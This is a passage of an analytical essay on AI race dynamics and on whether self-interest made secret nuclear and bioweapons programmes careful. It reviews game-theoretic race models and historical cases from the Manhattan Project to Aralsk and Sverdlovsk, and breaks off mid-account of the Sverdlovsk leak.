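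In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, a successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. Some hostile developers might have enmity that high.

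If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety level, s, by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, which measures how much capability counts relative to corner-cutting. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e, where e measures how much the teams dislike each other. But the cut also adds the same small amount of risk in the 1/n of cases the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), so teams take more care when capability counts for more relative to corner-cutting, when they dislike each other less, and when there are fewer of them.

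The result changes if every team can see how the others are doing. If the leading team is ahead of the second by a gap Δ, the second team can overtake it only by being at least Δ less safe. That stops being worthwhile for the second team once the leader's safety is down to Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level. At e = 1, a leader ahead by only 0.1 would accept a 90 per cent chance of disaster to stay in front.

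The average risks for μ = 2 come out as follows:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, knowledge increases the danger. Teams that know nothing choose a level of safety based on the average case, where full safety may be in their interest, but a team that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners immediately. The ranking of the two informed cases can reverse when both enmity and μ are low, but neither is ever safer than ignorance.

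This danger comes from how much a team minds losing, not from ignoring other people's deaths, since everyone in the race loses everything in a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, therefore consider a promise by all the developers to give away part of the prize. Suppose the winner must give half of it to causes that every developer values at 60 per cent of a win of its own. With two fully informed teams at e = 1, the promise lowers the risk from 42 to 28 per cent. The promise has to be credible, though, and a winner with a very powerful AI might be strong enough to break it.

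### Matching the most reckless rival

Polborn's model starts from Compton's fear that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. He quotes Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who recalled that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the possibility that a chain reaction would turn the earth under his rule into a glowing star. Polborn thinks this contributed to Hitler's decision not to pursue the bomb. This is one man's recollection, but if it is accurate, even Hitler saw a self-interested reason for caution. Polborn asks what happens to that fear when a rival is building the same thing.

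In his model, each of N players chooses how loosely to restrain its technology. A looser setting x makes the technology stronger but could set off a catastrophe that hits everybody. The chance of this is F(x_max), where x_max is the loosest setting that anyone chooses. If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize, and player i's chance of winning is its share of total strength, with each strength raised to the power α. Its expected payoff is

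U_i = [1 − F(x_max)] · π_i · x_i^α / Σ x_j^α − F(x_max).

Each player loses 1 in a catastrophe, and the prize is worth π_i to player i. A player with π = 0.1 therefore cares ten times as much about avoiding catastrophe as about winning. The exponent α sets how decisive a small lead is. A player whose technology is 1 per cent stronger than its only rival's wins just over half the time when α is 1, and 60 per cent of the time when α is 42.

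All the players end up at the same setting. The loosest setting alone determines the risk, so a player that is stricter than the loosest one gives up some chance of winning without gaining any safety. It therefore loosens its setting to match. The player that values winning most has the strongest temptation to loosen further, so its preferences decide whether a given setting will last, however cautious the others are.

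For a setting x to last, small steps beyond it must not pay. Polborn shows that this requires

((N−1)/N²) · απ/(1+π/N) ≤ ε(x),

where π belongs to the player keenest to win. The left side reflects what that player gains in the contest by loosening a little. On the right, ε(x) is the percentage fall in everyone's chance of survival when the loosest setting rises by 1 per cent.

With two players, π = 0.1 and a risk that rises linearly from zero at x = 1 to 90 per cent at x = 10, F(x) = (x−1)/10 and ε(x) = x/(11−x). At α = 1 the left side is about 0.024, below ε(1) = 0.1, so full safety can hold, and it can hold until α reaches 4.2. At α = 42 the left side is 1, and ε(x) doesn't reach 1 until x = 5.5. The safest equilibrium (a situation in which no player gains by changing its choice alone) therefore carries a 45 per cent risk of catastrophe, even though the gain from winning is only a tenth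 of the loss from catastrophe.

If both players start at full safety and one loosens by 1 per cent, the risk rises by a tenth of a percentage point and that player's chance of winning rises from 50 to about 60 per cent. That is worth doing even for a small prize. But the rival then does the same, the odds return to 50–50, and the added risk stays. Both players keep loosening in this way until any further step is too dangerous. By then each has an expected payoff of −0.42, compared with 0.05 if both had stayed at full safety.

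Distrust can make the outcome worse still. If one player drops all restraint, the other gains no safety by holding back, so zero restraint by both is also an equilibrium, whatever the value of α. In the example, this equilibrium carries a 90 per cent risk even at α = 1. Polborn, following earlier work on such games, expects players to settle on the safest equilibrium. This seems reasonable for players who can watch each other, but less so for two secretive developers who each suspect the other has already dropped its precautions.

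The danger can be greatest with just two rivals. Extra players don't make a catastrophe any less deadly for each player, but they do make a small extra step less likely to win the prize. Polborn finds that, as long as π is no more than 1, adding players makes the safest equilibrium safer or leaves it unchanged. The improvement is smaller than his condition suggests, because the condition rules out only small steps, and with many players a big jump can be worthwhile when a small one isn't. With jumps taken into account, the 45 per cent in the example falls to about 44 per cent with three players and 37 per cent with ten.

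Armstrong and colleagues mostly find that more teams add to the danger, contrary to Polborn's result. The results differ because the models rest on different assumptions about the extra competitor, and neither assumption is obviously right for AI. Polborn's result still suggests that a contest between two superpowers isn't safe just because it has two contestants.

### Can fear slow a race?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further than Polborn and argues that the size of the catastrophe does not affect whether a racing developer waits. If a disaster would hit every competitor equally no matter who deployed first, it makes deploying and waiting worse by the same amount, so it does not change the choice between them. This reasoning holds when a developer's own restraint would not lower the risk because a rival is about to take the same risk anyway, but it fails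 when waiting could persuade the rival to wait too.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If this risk is low, the only equilibrium is a race. At intermediate levels, the firms may either race or pace themselves, which means holding capability close to what safety allows. If the risk is high, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing is not.

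This is the strongest theoretical support for the self-interest argument when developers face rivals. Fear of disaster can restrain two selfish firms without a government or a treaty, provided that they know the danger is high and value the future enough. Impatience makes pacing harder, so the argument is weaker for a leader who expects to lose office soon. A hazard low enough to let the race continue still accumulates. A 2 per cent yearly chance of disaster becomes a chance of about 64 per cent over fifty years.

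Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest capabilities for a while, since a firm can then build up a lead before its rival responds. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that ignorance was safest. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so information can only tempt them to take more risk, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other continuously and are deterred from racing ahead by the prospect of a response. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption seems more realistic, because AI development goes on for years and developers have many chances to respond. If so, secretive developers will find it harder to restrain one another, even if each of them would like to.

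Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. When they race, they take 18 months and run a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. If they chose one common pace to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the risk would be about 6 per cent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparison between the two paces matters more than the exact figures. Even the slower pace accounts only for the laboratories' own stakes, not for what the public would lose.

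Gan separates two reasons why the laboratories rush. Each laboratory counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, and each can win a larger prize by arriving sooner. Each reason amplifies the other, so neither alone produces anything like the full race. Averaged over the two orders in which the reasons can be removed, the prize's share of the extra risk is about 65 per cent when the starting danger is 75 per cent, and 44 per cent when it is 25 per cent. Because Gan chose the strength of the contest to make the laboratories race at the assumed speed, these shares do not measure real companies.

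A single conscientious laboratory would achieve rather little in this model. If one of the three slows to the common pace while the other two do as they like, the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That reduction is about 27 per cent of what the same rule would achieve if it bound all three.

### Safety research spent on speed

Better safety techniques should lower the risk at any given speed, but they also make developers less afraid to go faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 per cent more productive would cut the risk from 75 to 63 per cent if the racing laboratories kept to their original pace. But they would respond by raising the share of their computing power used to make AI more capable from 50 to 61 per cent, so the risk would fall only to 66 per cent. With larger improvements in safety research, the extra speed cancels up to about a third of the reduction in risk.

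Something similar happens if an outside authority makes every laboratory raise the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent. The laboratories shift computing power from serving customers to capability, which then gets all the remaining 75 per cent. The risk still falls, to about 54 per cent, but if the laboratories chose their pace together, the same safety work would bring it down to about 4 per cent.

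Binder's essay describes a case in which better safety could do net harm. Suppose deploying a system carries a 60 per cent risk. A threatened government would deploy it at 50 per cent, but the rest of humanity would be better off waiting until the risk fell to 1 per cent. If a published technique cuts the risk to 45 per cent, the government will deploy the system even though the risk is still too high for everyone else. The argument depends on these thresholds, and a technique that cut the risk below 1 per cent would help everyone.

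*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that cheaper computing power can also improve or worsen safety, depending on whether additional computing power improves safety or performance faster. If a government subsidises AI firms in the hope that they will take more precautions, they may instead spend the money on getting ahead of their rivals.

### How people behave in a race

These models assume calculating players, but people may be more frightened or more competitive. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a simplified race in pairs. In each round, players chose safe or unsafe development. Safe development moved them forward one step, while unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's own chance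 of a setback if they won or tied. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

The researchers set the highest risk that a player could build up at 10, 60 or 90 per cent. They had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 than at 60 per cent, but they found no difference, and unsafe play was common even at 90 per cent. A player's general attitude to risk, which they tested separately, did not predict unsafe choices either.

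The rival's behaviour mattered more. For a player who was level in the race and had played safe last time, the odds of making an unsafe choice rose by roughly 80 per cent if the rival had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, but the evidence for this was weaker and depended on how the researchers analysed the data. The researchers looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the experiment should be repeated before anyone relies on either pattern.

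The risk in this experiment fell only on the player who took it, which is when self-interest is most likely to encourage caution. Yet raising the danger by half made no visible difference. Players risked only a setback in a game, though, and people might think harder about a danger that could kill them. The result is most worrying for moderate risks that a developer can accept as a normal part of the work.

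### When competition makes products safer

Competition can also give companies a reason to pay for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it for a customer chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency bears costs. Each agency can pay for extra safety training, which reduces these costs and lets it take customers from the others.

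Tsoy finds that competition generally makes these firms invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profits. The model's supplier may invest too little, because it has to bargain over its fees and doesn't collect the full value of its safety work. Minimum safety standards raise investment, but strict ones reduce profits and could drive the supplier out of the market.

The model covers everyday errors and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. Its firms gain from safety because mistakes are frequent and the firm that makes them soon bears the losses. In Polborn's contest, restraint weakens a player, and nobody is rewarded for preventing a catastrophe. A company could therefore be excellent at stopping its chatbot from insulting customers, because that is good for business, and still underinvest in preventing a rare loss of control.

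### What the models leave out

Most of the race models treat the harm from losing as fixed. Between states, losing might mean conquest, and coming close to winning might provoke an attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) counts war and being overtaken by a rival as dangers of an AI race alongside loss of control. Adding the risks of conquest and attack to the models could change the results in either direction. A state that expects to be conquered if it loses has more enmity, in Armstrong's sense, and will cut more corners, but it has a reason to slow down if it expects an attack when it gets too far ahead.

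The players in these models also usually know how their actions affect the risk. In Polborn's model, nobody knows the exact setting that triggers a catastrophe, but everyone agrees on the odds. Real developers disagree about the odds, and if the most confident one determines how fast they all move, the shared risk may be higher than the models imply.

In most of the race models, safety also reduces speed or strength. This is often true of testing and delay, but not of the basic control that makes a system usable, which a developer will put in even in the middle of a race. Competition discourages precautions that a working product doesn't need, such as spending another three months looking for a fault that may not exist.

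Every model here treats the developer as one person, as Waltz and Carlsmith mostly do. The company in the first example therefore gets exactly the 2 per cent risk it chooses, whatever its managers do.

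## What secret programmes guarded well

Secret weapons programmes have sometimes guarded carefully against dangers that threatened their leaders or the project itself. These cases are the best historical evidence for the self-interest argument. The earliest case dates from three years before the first nuclear explosion.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer gathered a handful of physicists in Berkeley, California, to work on bomb theory for what became the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what the explosion would do to the air. Nitrogen nuclei that collide violently enough can fuse and release energy. If the bomb made the air so hot that fusion produced heat faster than it could escape, the fire would spread around the world. Oppenheimer took the question to his superior,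 Arthur Compton, who drove him to a lake where they could talk in secret, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

Hans Bethe, who later headed the project's theoretical division, did an early calculation. In an interview published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015), he recalled finding that igniting the atmosphere was "just incredibly unlikely". Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. At Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, Teller then gave the problem to Emil Konopinski. Bethe considered it settled by Konopinski's much fuller calculations before the first test in July 1945. He said that he never thought about the atmosphere during the test. He worried that a part he had helped to design would fail and the bomb would fizzle.

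Others may have been less sure. Polborn writes that the scientists did not agree, and quotes a story in which Enrico Fermi, on the drive to the test, said that igniting the atmosphere would take a miracle and put the chance of a miracle at about ten per cent. Fermi was joking, and Bethe thought he was trying to relieve the tension. A report that Konopinski, Teller and a colleague wrote in 1946, a year after the test, is better evidence of doubt. They concluded that the air would lose heat faster than the reaction could supply it, but still called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

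The limit of three in a million attributed to Compton goes back to a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him. Horgan gives her number as one in three million, a ninth of the figure Polborn quotes from a later history. Bethe said that Compton had never seen the calculations, that Buck had "completely misunderstood" him, and that there was no chance of ignition at all. In his 1956 memoir, Compton wrote that the bombs must never be made unless the physicists reached a firm conclusion that they could not explode the air or the sea, but he gave no number. So the project's leaders wanted a convincing answer before going ahead, but there is no good evidence that anybody calculated a probability and compared it with a limit.

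The episode still supports the self-interest argument. The people asking about the danger would have been killed by it, and they were also the people best able to work out the answer. But the check took only some of a few physicists' time and gave the Germans no advantage. Polborn suggests that a more realistic estimate of the risk, allowing for mistakes in the theory, might have been about 1 per cent. Nobody knows whether the project would have stopped for a risk of that size during a war.

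Speer's report of Hitler's displeasure is weaker evidence than it looks. Speer had asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction could run out of control, and got no final answer. But Speer also remembered Hitler joking that scientists might set the globe on fire one day, though Hitler would not live to see it. By Speer's account, Germany gave up on the bomb in 1942 after the physicists told him it would take at least three or four years. That was too long to affect the war, which is enough to explain the decision without fear of a runaway reaction.

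### Always and never

The leader of a state with nuclear weapons faces what Peter Feaver, in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), called the always/never dilemma. The weapons must always work when the leader orders their use, and must never go off otherwise. Measures that help meet one requirement tend to make the other harder to meet. A lock that only the president can open stops a rebellious colonel, but it also stops a loyal one if the enemy kills the president first. Letting colonels fire on their own judgement solves that problem, but then a rebellious one can fire without orders.

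Use control means the locks, custody rules and procedures that stop anyone from using a weapon without the leader's order. A leader could lose his office or his life if a weapon were misused, so the self-interest argument predicts that leaders will adopt use control. They generally have, in quite different ways.

Soviet leaders relied on keeping warheads away from the soldiers who would fire them. In the early Cold War the ministry that built the warheads also had custody of them, with the security services closely involved. Later a separate branch of the defence ministry, the 12th Main Directorate, ran the storage depots, and its officers did not answer to the missile and bomber commanders. A general who turned against the Kremlin would have needed the custodians' help to get warheads. The Soviets also built triple security fences around their missile silos. As Sagan points out, the fences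 protected the warheads from theft and sabotage but helped American photo analysts find the silos, which made them easier to attack.

The United States turned to technical controls for its nuclear weapons. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission held the first bombs, but by the end of the 1950s most of the arsenal had passed to the armed forces, and some weapons were loaded on European allies' aircraft. Members of Congress who toured the bases in late 1960 found allied fighters carrying American bombs with only one American sentry standing by. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, known as permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe.

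Strategic Air Command was much less keen on locking its own bombers and missiles, because a lock might prevent it from firing. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote that the command set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to a value every crew knew and left them that way until 1977. The Air Force has denied this. The navy's missile submarines had no coded control until the 1990s. In the United States, preventing unauthorised use first became the priority where a president took a personal interest, while the services held out longest for weapons that would always fire when ordered.

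Pakistan relies more on an organisation, the Strategic Plans Division. Army officers run it, and it looks after the arsenal for the National Command Authority, which was created in 2000. The division has thousands of guards, screens the staff, and monitors scientists even after they retire. Much of this came after Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran the country's main uranium enrichment laboratory, sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea from the late 1980s. Pakistan had let him buy parts abroad in secret with few questions asked, which helped it to get the bomb but also made him very hard to supervise. How much the army's leaders knew about his sales is still disputed, so it isn't clear how far he betrayed them.

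Each country's system reflects what its leaders feared. The Kremlin worried about its own officers, and Kennedy worried about American weapons on allied soil. Pakistan's generals worry about infiltrators at home and about India or the United States seizing the arsenal. As far as outsiders know, nobody has stolen a complete nuclear weapon or fired one without permission in any of the three countries, which counts in Waltz's favour.

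### South Africa's careful engineers

South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret, dismantled them around 1990 and admitted to them in 1993. NTI, an American nuclear security non-profit, reports in its *South Africa Nuclear Overview* that officials disagree even about when the programme began, with dates ranging from 1974 to 1977. F. W. de Klerk, the president who ended it, said that the Cabinet never discussed it and that only people who needed to know were told, according to Engineering News' *Koeberg contract and SA's covert nuclear arms programme*. Sagan expected poor safety in programmes of this kind.

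Engineers at Armscor, the state arms company that took over South Africa's nuclear weapons work, found the country's first device below their own standards, even though they had no foreign inspectors to satisfy. The programme could still draw on foreign experience. Wisconsin Project's *South Africa's Nuclear Autopsy* says that scientists at the country's atomic energy agency routinely searched the open literature, including US Navy manuals on nuclear weapon safety. Storage also improved. Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *CNS Resources on South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* records that one early device spent some time in an abandoned coal mine before it went to a special vault at Armscor's site. Armscor later kept its weapons in separated parts so that no single person could assemble one.

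South Africa's nuclear weapons programme is evidence that self-interest can make a secretive developer careful, because nobody outside made its engineers be careful. But its leaders gave up very little to allow that care. Kelley (2020), an American weapons engineer who investigated the programme for the International Atomic Energy Agency, found that engineers, physicists, policymakers and soldiers often worked at cross purposes. In his account the weapons were late and had no purpose. South Africa had no nuclear-armed neighbour to beat, and its government planned to reveal the bombs only if the threat of a Soviet-backed invasion grew much worse, so a few years' delay did almost no harm. A government in a close race would have had to weigh each of the engineers' objections against the risk of losing its lead.

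Most of the evidence also comes from people who worked on the programme. The engineers' standards covered security and reliability as well as safety, so they don't show how much Armscor would have spent on preventing accidents alone.

### Saddam Hussein's advance orders

Saddam Hussein was unusually protective of his power. The Iraq Survey Group, which investigated his weapons programmes after the 2003 invasion, found that he held every top position in the state. According to an extract from its findings in Daily Alert, he also personally controlled Iraq's biological weapons and chose their targets in early January 1991, just before the Gulf War. If fear of disloyalty always led to tight use control, only Saddam would have been able to decide to launch.

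Saddam gave some officers that decision in advance. According to Sagan, senior commanders in the Special Security Organization, which helped protect the regime, had 25 missiles with biological warheads and 50 chemical warheads. They had orders to fire at Israel if they believed that nuclear weapons had hit Baghdad, either from what they saw or because they had lost all contact with the capital. Saddam had described similar orders to visiting American senators in April 1990. He said the missile bases had to know what to do without hearing from him, because an atomic bomb might fall while he was meeting his commanders.

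Saddam chose "always" over "never" because he feared being cut off more than he feared misuse. The risk of misuse was real. On 28 January 1991 American aircraft bombed an ammunition bunker outside Basra, and the explosion was so large that the Soviets and the Israelis, who had satellite data, asked Washington whether it had used a nuclear weapon. After another huge blast, a British soldier announced over an open radio that "the blokes have just nuked Kuwait". An Iraqi missile officer had no satellite data and no realistic way to ask Washington. Coalition aircraft were also bombing Baghdad's communications, so a conventional attack could have produced one of the two signs he was waiting for.

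No officer fired. A follower of Waltz could credit their good judgement, or they may simply have stayed in contact with Baghdad. Saddam's other appointments give little reason to trust the officers' judgement. In the Washington Institute's *Captured Documents* (2010), the historian Kevin Woods reports senior Iraqi officers as saying that Saddam chose the commanders of the Special Republican Guard, the unit that protected him from a coup, out of nepotism and for their stupidity and cowardice. Such a commander is unlikely to lead a coup, but he is also poorly suited to telling a nuclear explosion from a burning ammunition dump.

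The details of the orders are uncertain. Washington Institute's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction* says Saddam meant to launch if any weapon of mass destruction hit Baghdad, and names targets in both Saudi Arabia and Israel. MERIP's *Nuclear Counterproliferation in the Middle East* (1995) says the orders also covered enemy troops. Iraqi officials had an obvious reason to describe the weapons as a last resort. UNSCOM (1995), the United Nations commission that supervised Iraq's disarmament, reported their statement about the advance orders but warned that it did not prove Iraq would only have retaliated. Some Iraqi documents pointed to plans for a surprise attack.

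Even so, the case exposes a gap in the self-interest argument, because Saddam loosened control of his weapons to protect himself. The captured records suggest he sincerely believed the United States might launch a nuclear strike even if he did not use them first.

### Offering safety help to rivals

A state has a selfish reason to help prevent accidents in other countries that could harm it. The United States has acted on this several times. Kennedy's officials wanted the Soviet Union to adopt locks on its warheads like the American ones, and in December 1962 a senior Pentagon lawyer, John McNaughton, described the general idea in a public speech, partly so that the Soviets would hear it. The idea was easy for them to accept because they could build their own locks without letting an American near a warhead.

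Help that involved equipment and visits caused more trouble. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid for secure containers, safer railway wagons and better fences for Russia's warheads. The Russians took the equipment but for years kept Americans away from many of the sites, because visitors who learned how a depot was guarded would also learn its weaknesses. Russia ended most of the cooperation in the 2010s, as relations worsened.

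Pride and American law were obstacles to helping France, but from the early 1970s American scientists secretly advised the French on their nuclear arsenal, including its safety. The political scientist Richard Ullman, who revealed the arrangement in 1989, wrote that the Americans got round restrictions on sharing secrets by listening to French plans and saying whether they were on the right track. French governments had told voters that their bomb made the country independent of the United States, so they had reason to keep quiet about the help.

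Pakistan was even more suspicious. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Bush administration had secretly spent almost $100 million to help secure Pakistan's nuclear weapons, including on training, helicopters and night-vision goggles. The administration decided not to share the warhead locks themselves, partly for legal reasons. The Pakistanis feared that American devices might contain a hidden switch for disabling their warheads, and would not show the Americans where much of the other equipment went. Their suspicion was reasonable, since the United States was also one of the countries that might try to seize the arsenal.

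Sagan had expected help to run into such problems. He thought American officials would hesitate for fear of seeming to approve of new nuclear states, and those states' officers would hesitate for fear of revealing their weaknesses. He also worried that if the help worked, a government that believed its weapons were safe might keep more of them ready to fire, much as the racing laboratories in Gan's model speed up when safety research improves.

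*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), by the American policy research organisation RAND, applies the Cold War example to AI. RAND thinks the United States may again want to make a competitor safer out of self-interest, but warns that technical help with safety could also make Chinese AI more capable. It therefore suggests the two countries might do better to discuss how they manage risk and report incidents. That would avoid the problem of hidden switches, though a secretive developer might not want to report its incidents to a rival either.

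RAND also argues that contact between experts has to begin well before a government needs it. US-China nuclear cooperation shows how fragile such contact can be. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) remembers China as a latecomer that was eager to learn about civil nuclear safety and security after the political opening of the early 1970s. In 2016 the United States and China opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing. NTI (2026) reports that rivalry has since derailed the official work. Experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026, but only unofficially.

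### Which dangers leaders pay to prevent

Leaders in these cases seem to act more readily to prevent disloyalty and theft than to prevent harm to workers and neighbours. The United States is a good test because there is a public record of how it handled both. Kennedy ordered the locks for the nuclear weapons in Europe about eighteen months after the congressional tour. In 1974 engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for much of the safety work on American weapons, warned the government that a fire or crash might set off some of the older bombs carried by aircraft, and they wanted those bombs modified or retired. In 1980 a B-52 with nuclear weapons on board burned for about three hours at an air base in North Dakota, and only a strong wind kept the flames away from the weapons. The Air Force took the missiles that most worried the engineers off its alert bombers in 1990, sixteen years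 after the warning.

That comparison fits the pattern, but it could also reflect what each president knew. Members of Congress and scientists told Kennedy about the unguarded bombs, while the 1974 warning went to much more junior officials, and later presidents may never have heard of it. The armed forces also resisted both kinds of precaution.

An example from France is harder to dismiss. In April 1961, French generals in Algeria rebelled against President de Gaulle while a nuclear device was waiting in the Sahara for a test. The government rushed the test, which Sagan attributes to fear that rebel units would seize the device. Haste makes accidents more likely, so de Gaulle's government accepted a greater danger to the people at the site to remove a danger to itself.

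Some evidence points the other way. In 1968 the Pentagon required that a new weapon have less than a one in a million chance of producing a nuclear explosion in an accident. This demanding standard addressed accidents rather than treason or theft. South Africa's engineers cared about accidents too. But an accidental nuclear explosion would have been a disaster for the leaders as well, and might have looked like an attack.

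Smaller accidents got less attention. In January 1966 a B-52 broke up over Palomares in Spain, and two of its bombs scattered plutonium over farmland without a nuclear explosion. The United States cut back its armed bomber patrols but kept flying them for two more years, until another crash contaminated the ice near Thule in Greenland. Workers in the factories that made the plutonium often had even less protection. So whether the harm would reach the leaders matters more than whether it came from theft or an accident.

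Spending on loyalty did not always secure it either. The Manhattan Project surrounded its scientists with guards, censors and investigators, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs still passed its secrets to the Soviet Union from inside Los Alamos. Its leaders had at least tried hard to stop spies. A leak of germs from a biological weapons laboratory, by contrast, would mainly sicken its workers and the nearest town, often far from the capital. If leaders protect themselves first, secret biological programmes should have guarded their secrets much better than they contained their germs.

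## Accidents and safety culture in secret bioweapons programmes

The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, from 1928 until the early 1990s. The programme's scientists knew that the germs they handled could kill them, and many lived with their families close to the laboratories. The state could also afford good equipment, so this should be a favourable case for the argument that self-interest leads developers to control dangerous technology.

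Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, estimates that the Soviet bioweapons programme employed about 65,000 people in 40 to 50 facilities. The Ministry of Defence ran its own institutes and also directed Biopreparat, a network that posed as a civilian drug company. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons while it was expanding the programme, so it needed to hide the work even from most of the people involved. Each secret project had a "legend", a cover story that presented it as peaceful or defensive work. Zilinskas (2006), in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*, writes that most of the staff on the main weapons projects did not know the ultimate purpose of their work.

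The programme did invest in containment. Smithson, who has visited 16 of its sites, lists sealed rooms with airlocks, low air pressure so that any leak would draw air inwards, protective suits with their own air supply, exhaust filters, safety showers and isolation wards. Scientists who worked with dangerous germs also received vaccines, which had harsh side effects.

Soviet leaders could react sharply to accidents that happened near them. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that in 1937 Abram Berlin, deputy director of an army germ warfare institute just outside Moscow, caught plague in an experiment. He didn't realise he was infected and travelled into the city to report on his work. He infected two other people, and all three died. Kremlin officials decided that the institute was endangering Moscow and moved it to an island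 about 350 kilometres away. Some Russian accounts date Berlin's death to 1939 and place him at a civilian institute in Saratov, in which case his death can't explain the move. If Zilinskas is right, the move protected Moscow but did not make the work itself safer.

### Aralsk, 1971

In July 1971 a research ship, the *Lev Berg*, left Aralsk, a port of about 50,000 people on the northern shore of the Aral Sea in Soviet Kazakhstan, to study the damage irrigation projects were doing to the sea. The Soviet military tested biological weapons in the open air on Vozrozhdeniye Island, in the same sea. On 6 August a 24-year-old fisheries scientist on board fell ill. She went home to Aralsk with a fever, developed a rash and recovered. Her nine-year-old brother fell ill on 27 August, and a paediatrician diagnosed hives.

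*The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan* (Tucker and Zilinskas, 2002) published the secret medical report on the outbreak. Ten people caught smallpox, and the three who died, a young woman and two babies, were the only ones who had not been vaccinated. Doctors understandably took about six weeks to recognise the disease, because the Soviet Union had eliminated it in 1936 and had not had even an imported outbreak for ten years.

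Once doctors had the diagnosis, health officials vaccinated nearly 50,000 people in less than two weeks, isolated hundreds, and stopped almost all traffic into and out of the town. But the Soviet government did not tell the World Health Organization about the outbreak, although an international agreement required it to. Alan Zelicoff, a physician who analysed the outbreak for Tucker and Zilinskas, writes that senior leaders, starting with the KGB chief Yuri Andropov, suppressed the news. He thinks this exposed all of Central Asia to a potentially catastrophic epidemic.

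Nobody has proved where the virus came from. The Soviet report suggested that the scientist had caught it ashore in one of the ports, or that the virus had travelled overland from Afghanistan, where smallpox still circulated. No one had reported cases along that route, but the Soviet government hid this outbreak and could have hidden others. The scientist disputed important details of the official account when Zelicoff reached her by telephone in 2002.

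The other explanation is a weapons test. RFE/RL quotes Pyotr Burgasov, a retired general and former senior figure in the programme, as saying in late 2001 that a smallpox test had caused deaths in Aralsk after a research boat came within 15 kilometres of the island. Smithson treats a test as the established cause, Tucker and Zilinskas consider it the likely one, and Rigdon and Fricker call the evidence circumstantial. There is reason to doubt Burgasov, who had spent years defending a false account of a later accident, but this time he was admitting something that embarrassed the programme he had served. A test seems the most likely cause.

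The military had taken some care in choosing the site. In the testing season the wind usually blew towards a shore about 125 kilometres away, so Tucker and Zilinskas think there was very little risk of germs reaching a town. This did not protect the people on a ship that sailed too close without knowing what the island was for. Testing continued after the outbreak, and in the 1980s up to 800 scientists and soldiers worked on the island in the busiest months.

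### Sverdlovsk, 1979

Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, is an industrial city in the Urals. In 1949 the Soviet military set up a laboratory at Compound 19, well outside the city limits. Within fifteen years the city had spread around the site, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*. The Ministry of Defence upgraded the laboratory anyway, so that it could produce anthrax for weapons. By 1979 Sverdlovsk had 1.2 million people.

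Some workers at Compound 19 had complained of anthrax spores in the air, clogged filters and neglected maintenance checks, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026).

According to Scientific American, on 2 April 1979 the day crew removed two filters from an exhaust system to test them. They later said they had told the operations centre not to run the equipment until the filters were back. The night crew did not get the message and started work as usual. Because of the missing filters, another one clogged and burst. A worker immediately noticed the change in air pressure, but the 30 or 40 people on the shift needed three hours to shut everything down, while spores escaped through a chimney.

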